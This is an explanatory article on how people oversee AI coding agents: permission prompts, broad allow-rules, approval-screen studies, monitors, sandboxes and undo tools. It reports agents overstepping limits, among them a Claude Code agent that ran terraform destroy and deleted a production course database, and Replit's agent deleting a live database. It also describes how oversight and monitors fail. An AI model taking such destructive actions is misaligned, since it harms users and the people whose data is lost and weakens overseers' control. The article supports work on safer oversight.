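| Review its changes step by step | 30.8% |
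| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

Anthropic found a similar shift in its usage data. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

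That is plausible, but there are other explanations. A new user who is prompted before every step can refuse it then, and so has less need to interrupt. The comparison is also between accounts with different amounts of use, and someone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is probably unusually keen and might have preferred more automation from the start.

Watching an agent also catches some problems better than others. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users usually have a few minutes to notice that an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but `find . -delete` can empty a small folder in less than a second. Checking afterwards is then too late unless there is a backup.

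### Settings that stop the questions

Many users have turned off the prompts for some or all commands. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule, a setting that lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

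Many of the rules are much broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% cover an interpreter, a program that runs code. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows every command that begins with `python`. Since a Python program can delete files, send data and start other programs, this rule allows almost everything. If both percentages refer to all active users, nearly everyone who has written a rule has one this broad.

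An allow-rule can still be a good decision. A developer who runs an agent in a disposable copy of a project risks little, and Anthropic does not report how many of these users were doing that. But that one decision applies to every matching command afterwards. At the invented rate of 1 in 2,000, a developer whose agent runs 20 Python commands a day should expect a harmful one about every 100 working days, and nobody would review it before it ran. A few minutes spent narrowing the rule would therefore be far more useful than the same time spent reviewing a single prompt.

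Users also rarely revisit these decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that "always allow" answers steadily expand an agent's permissions, and that none of the 21 products it reviewed had a systematic way to reduce them again. In Claude Code, auto mode partly corrects this by suspending rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

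### A production database

On the evening of February 26, 2026, an agent deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club, a platform for free online courses. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Alexey Grigorev, who founded the platform, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He gives the most detailed account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

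He managed the servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from written descriptions. Terraform keeps a state file that records what it has built. `terraform plan` lists the changes it would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file.

Grigorev wanted the new website to share the existing Terraform setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it. He had also recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls that the agent listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He stopped it, but it had already created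 some of them.

He then told the agent to find and delete only these duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive with the old state file to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one, it wrote that it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler".

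This seemed logical to him, since Terraform had created the duplicates and should be able to remove them, so he let it go ahead. It deleted the database, the network and the servers.

Rootly's summary of the interview refers to a command that Grigorev approved, but he was running Claude Code in the mode that skips permission checks, so there was probably no prompt to approve. He saw the agent's message and did not stop the agent. His timeline also mentions Terraform's auto-approve option. Without that option, Terraform lists what it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes".

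Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop that left the automation without an accurate record of what really existed. That mistake explains the duplicates, but by the time of the deletion Terraform had an accurate list of the real platform, and Grigorev's understanding was out of date.

He teaches Terraform and could read the command. He had also read the agent's message, and the command was right for the situation he thought he was in. An ordinary permission prompt showing `terraform destroy` would probably not have helped, because he already knew what it would show. A list of the resources to be destroyed would have helped, since he would surely have recognized his own database.

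His choice looks reasonable given what he believed at the time. He thought that the state file listed only duplicates, which would make p almost zero, and that a backup from 2 a.m. that day would limit any loss to less than a day of data. But the deletion was certain to hit the platform, and it also removed the backups. Grigorev faced the possibility that the older courses' data was gone for good. AWS had kept a copy that he could not see, and restored it 24 hours later, after he had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

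He also had reasons to doubt his beliefs. The hundred unexpected resources had shown him that evening that his picture of the setup was wrong, and he had just given the agent a file that described the real platform. Reading the list of resources would have taken about a minute. Even if he had put the chance of a mix-up at only 1 in 100 and the loss at 100 hours, and had an 88% chance of spotting the database, reading the list would have saved him about 53 minutes on average.

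Afterwards Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and began reviewing every plan himself. He also made backups that Terraform cannot delete and turned on deletion protection for the database. The first two measures focus his attention on a few important commands, and the others reduce the loss if he misses something. He still uses agents because they save time, and he told Rootly that for a one-person project he accepts the risk of keeping development and production in one AWS account.

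### Where the reasonable choice goes wrong

The argument for skipping depends on users knowing roughly what p and L are, and experience is a poor guide to p. If 1 command in 2,000 is harmful, 61% of users will get through their first 1,000 commands without running a harmful one. If the rate is 1 in 20,000, 95% will. A developer with 1,000 harmless approvals therefore has little evidence about which rate applies, though it may feel like a lot. The risk can also rise sharply from one command to the next, as it did when Grigorev's agent replaced the state file.

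People can also misjudge p because a task seems easy. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues thought shopping was trivial and wanted few checks, although the agents often failed at it.

They can misjudge L too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Both preferences make sense, but a command that prints login keys is also read-only, and players of the approval game often approve such commands. Similarly, Grigorev knew he had backups but had never tested whether he could restore one.

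Some survey results don't fit the idea that people adjust their attention to the risk. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. If knowing of such problems raised people's estimate of the risk, the first group should have been less likely to do this. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often they had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where failures can injure people, also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. They may have had other protections or handed over more work to agents, but the survey found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy used more safeguards.

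In Anthropic's data, experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as beginners. By the inequality, they should read more, because people who can read commands gain the most from reading them. They may give clearer instructions and have better backups, which would lower p and L, or they may have become complacent. The data can't separate these explanations.

Sometimes one person saves the time and another bears the loss. The developer with the three-hour deadline saved time by not reading, but if an approved command had leaked customer data, the customers would have been harmed. If the students' work on Grigorev's platform had been lost, the students would have borne much of the loss. A developer who counts only their own hours in L can estimate every quantity in the inequality correctly and still read too little.

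## Four approval screens compared

Reading a permission prompt is worthwhile when it is quick or when the reader is likely to recognize the harm, and the screen's design affects both. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a comparison of four designs. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each design. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an AI agent, 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke an instruction the user had given.

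### One request on four screens

In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. But the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, which the auditor was not supposed to get.

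The four screens present such a request differently:

- The description screen shows only a short description of the action, like most existing prompts.
- The arguments screen adds the exact details, such as the name of the file and the recipient.
- The log screen adds the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent has done, in order of time. One entry records that the agent selected the raw rows.
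- The consequence screen contains the same facts as the log screen in a different arrangement. The user's instruction comes first, word for word. Directly above the buttons, a statement reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind the statement.

Even an expert could not tell from the description or arguments screen what is wrong with `report.csv`, just as an expert can't tell what `cargo build` will do. With the log screen, anyone who connects the right entries can see the problem. The consequence screen shows that connection, but the reviewer must still decide whether the action breaks the instruction.

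The requests involved email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing, so reviewers did not need to know how to use the shell. They only had to compare an outcome with an instruction, which a beginner can do.

### Better judgment and more refusals

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
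| Arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

(The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire on which higher numbers mean more demanding work.)

The d′ column is calculated from the two columns before it. With the consequence screen, reviewers refused 75.8% of the unsafe requests and 14.2% of the harmless ones, so d′ is z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 0.70 − (−1.07) = 1.77. By this measure, reviewers got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones with each addition to the screen.

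They also became readier to refuse in general. They refused 26.7% of all requests with the description screen, 33.3% with the arguments screen, 40.0% with the log and 45.0% with the consequence screen. The companion measure to d′, called the criterion, captures this leaning:

c = −½ × [z(share of unsafe requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests refused)]

A positive c means users lean toward approval, and zero means they lean neither way. The value of c fell from 0.75 with the description screen to 0.56, 0.35 and 0.19 with the other three.

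Unsafe approvals fell more because reviewers became more willing to refuse than because they got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. If reviewers had only become more willing to refuse, with d′ still at 1.26, unsafe approvals would have fallen from 55% to about 33%, and reviewers would have refused about 21% of the harmless requests. If only d′ had improved, unsafe approvals would have fallen to about 45%.

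That was an improvement in this study because half of the requests were unsafe and reviewers with the description screen approved too many. At work, where dangerous requests are rare, it would be a nuisance, so reviewers would probably soon start approving more and the 24.2% would rise. The gain in d′ is more likely to last, though Hossain and colleagues did not test whether it holds when dangerous requests are rare.

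The consequence screen took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the description screen and caught 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests. If 1 request in 2,000 is dangerous, the extra checking saves time overall only if a mistake wastes more than about 30 hours. For 200 prompts in an afternoon, the consequence screen would take almost two hours, and the description screen a little under one.

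### What 20 people per screen can show

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the description screen and the log screen, a drop that is probably too large to be due to chance.

Rearranging the same facts helped less, if at all. After adjusting for task type, workflow length and request order, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The time saving is slightly more certain, at 5.4 seconds per decision with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0. For harmless requests, the interval includes a loss of almost 11 points.

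The benefit also disappeared where reviewers most needed it, in requests where the problem depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others.

Hossain and colleagues call their analyses exploratory and did not register them in advance. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and none of the data was their own. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, too few to show whether they would still read the statement after fifty prompts.

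### Making checking cheaper

People may accept wrong AI advice because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 participants. Each participant had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, usually 80% accurate, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw its route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as a written list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

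In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted line made no clear difference to how often people followed a wrong suggestion. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are hard to solve alone, people who saw the line followed clearly fewer wrong suggestions. Written moves describing the same route helped no more than a bare suggestion because they were so laborious to trace through the maze. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which fits the idea that users partly choose how carefully to look.

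Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. Their results also suggest why a log might be less useful than a consequence statement with the same facts. A log is like the written moves in their study, because the reader has to follow it step by step to find where something went wrong.

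The mazes made this kind of aid easier to use because everyone knows that a route can't go through a wall. People who looked at the line could recognize the error without training. A beginner could likewise recognize an error from a list of the files that a `find` command would delete, but not from an explanation of the command's syntax.

### Who supplies the facts

"Delete old logs" is also quick to read, but it doesn't make the command any easier to check, because the agent wrote both. The statement on the consequence screen comes from a monitor, a separate program that records what the agent does. When the agent creates a file, the monitor notes every source the agent drew on and treats the file as derived from all of them.

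Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues created a new display for reviewing a web agent's work, which put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had supposedly met. They added the marks by hand but based them on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met also got a check mark.

Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy, two judgments out of 48, did not come from catching more errors. Their average confidence in these mistakes rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the prominent check marks contributed.

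In the study by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy better with the consequence screen than with the log, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 unsafe requests and 120 harmless ones. It raised an alert for 107 of the unsafe requests, allowed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other six. It also raised alerts for five of the harmless ones. At these rates, if 1 request in 100 were unsafe, about 18% of alerts would be for unsafe requests. The monitor caught 86% of the problems that depended on earlier steps when the record was complete, and 64% when the researchers removed part of it.

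The volunteers saw only correct consequence statements. Nobody has yet tested how people respond when a statement is wrong or omits the crucial step, and Hossain and colleagues say this needs to be studied next. Consequence statements could easily cause the same errors as other aids, with reviewers approving whatever the statements don't flag.

### Forcing people to think first

Another approach leaves the information unchanged and makes it harder for people to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs. Some participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to make their own decision first, and some had to wait 30 seconds.

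The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows what people did:

| | Chose the right ingredient, all meals | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| AI with an ordinary explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
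| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse than people without AI. The results didn't differ clearly between the three designs, so clicking, deciding and waiting may work about equally well.

Across all meals, forcing hardly changed total accuracy. It helped considerably in the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from roughly 72% to 67% in those cases. On these numbers, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and coding agents propose dangerous commands far less often than that. It could still be worthwhile for a few kinds of command where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal. A 30-second wait on every prompt would add up to 50 minutes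 over 100 prompts.

Forcing people to decide first helps those who could have found the right answer themselves. The participants without AI found it about half the time, so they had some judgment to rely on. A beginner who has to decide whether to approve a `find` command before seeing its description has very little such judgment.

Reminders about automation bias require even less effort from users, and the fixed "Verify" label in Skitka's simulator had no detectable effect. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will still require providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

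### Running the command in a copy

Other measures protect users who don't read the prompt at all. One is to run the command somewhere harmless and look at what it does. Wu and colleagues built a tool for this called Caper, which works inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own files:

1. Caper saves the state of the container and turns off its network connection.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which outside servers it tries to contact.
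3. It condenses the record, which typically runs to tens of kilobytes, into a report of about one kilobyte.
4. A second AI model compares the report with the user's request. If the effects fit, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

This gives the reviewing model the information missing from the text of `make clean && make`. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of their safe twins, for a d′ of about 3.3. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 71.6% with no approval step.

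Observing the effects was important. When Wu and colleagues had the same model predict the effects instead, from the command and the files it used, even fewer tasks ended in harm (3.9%), but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it was uncertain what the commands would do.

Caper adds little time. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the container added half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. The larger drawback is unfinished work. On SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which a reasonable request can lead to harm, the agent completed 48.6% of tasks safely with Caper and 57.4% with no approval step. But Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%.

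Caper also can't safely try out every command. Restoring the container can't undo a message that has already been sent, so the network has to be off during the trial, but many ordinary tasks need it to download packages or reach a server. A useful trial run of `terraform destroy` would need a connection to the cloud service, and with that connection the command would delete real resources. Malicious code might also run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

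Wu and colleagues tested Caper only with AI reviewers. Its reports could also improve a permission prompt, since a beginner can judge a warning like "deletes 214 files, including photographs". It is unknown whether people would read such a line more carefully than they read commands.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

A cruder measure is a sandbox, an environment where commands can reach only certain files or servers, so a mistake inside it can't spread. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent products and found that, in April 2026, 16 had some way to set such limits and 15 had approval prompts.

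A sandbox's protection does not depend on anyone's attention or knowledge. If the sandbox contains only a copy of one project, a beginner who approves everything can lose only that copy.

Sandboxes often block things that ordinary work needs. Zhong and colleagues found some that blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Some agents then ask the user to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, which brings back the prompt the sandbox was supposed to replace. In 112 routine file tasks, Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.1 or fewer for Claude Code and Copilot, because it often had to run a command twice. Repeated requests to leave the sandbox also push users to turn it off.

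Loose limits avoid this friction but protect less. The survey of 21 products traces the deletion of a live database by Replit's agent in July 2025 to limits that let the agent write to that database during development work. Even tight limits can't protect the files the agent needs for its task. In the reports of actual harm and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues collected, 42% involved something outside the project folder, so in most cases the damage was confined to files that an ordinary project sandbox would leave exposed.

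Zhong and colleagues propose asking about files instead of commands. Their file system, YoloFS, would let `cargo build` start without a prompt. If the malicious component then tried to read the user's login key, YoloFS would pause it and ask whether to allow access to that particular file. The user could refuse once or permanently, and the rule would apply to any command that tried to read the file. YoloFS needed 0.4 prompts per task in the routine tests, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code and 1.3 for Copilot. (Codex also needed 0.4, with its sandbox.)

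A user still has to know which files are sensitive. The prompt for the login key shows the path `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, which many beginners do not recognize. Designers could serve beginners better by blocking a list of sensitive locations in advance, although this would sometimes interfere with legitimate work.

### Undo

YoloFS also makes most changes reversible. It records the agent's writes, deletions and renames in a separate store, and leaves the user's real files alone until the user accepts the changes at the end of the session. After each command, the agent sees a summary of what changed and can go back to an earlier state.

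Zhong and colleagues tried this with Claude Code on the 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, including one where a program meant to check code for errors had deleted two files. In the other three, it took the damage for normal behavior. In one of those, a script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered part of the job. In all 11 projects, the user's real files were still intact, and the user could have rejected the changes.

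YoloFS gave less protection when Wu and colleagues tested it on their own dangerous tasks. The agent undid its changes in 66 of 102 runs, and 35.3% of the runs ended in harm. That was half the rate with no approval step but more than four times Caper's. However, the test left out the final human review that YoloFS relies on to catch what the agent misses.

So undo still requires some reading, but at the end of the session, when the user sees a list of changed files instead of a series of commands. This suits beginners, who can recognize their own files, but a long session may change hundreds of them, and a user who has stopped reading prompts may accept the list just as quickly. Undo is also no longer available once the user accepts the changes, and in the reports of harm that Zhong and colleagues collected, 10% of users noticed the damage only later.

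YoloFS read and wrote files about as fast as the ordinary Linux file system, and took just 3.5 extra seconds to save more than 100,000 files at the end of a large build. It runs only on Linux, though. Git can also undo changes and is more widely available, but it covers only the files the user has told it to track, and an agent can delete its history along with everything else.

Undo can't bring back information that has left the computer. About 17% of the harmful operations in the reports were leaks of passwords, keys or other secrets. On SABER, which includes such leaks, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% without any protection. Undo on Grigorev's laptop also wouldn't have restored his database, because the deletion happened on Amazon's servers.
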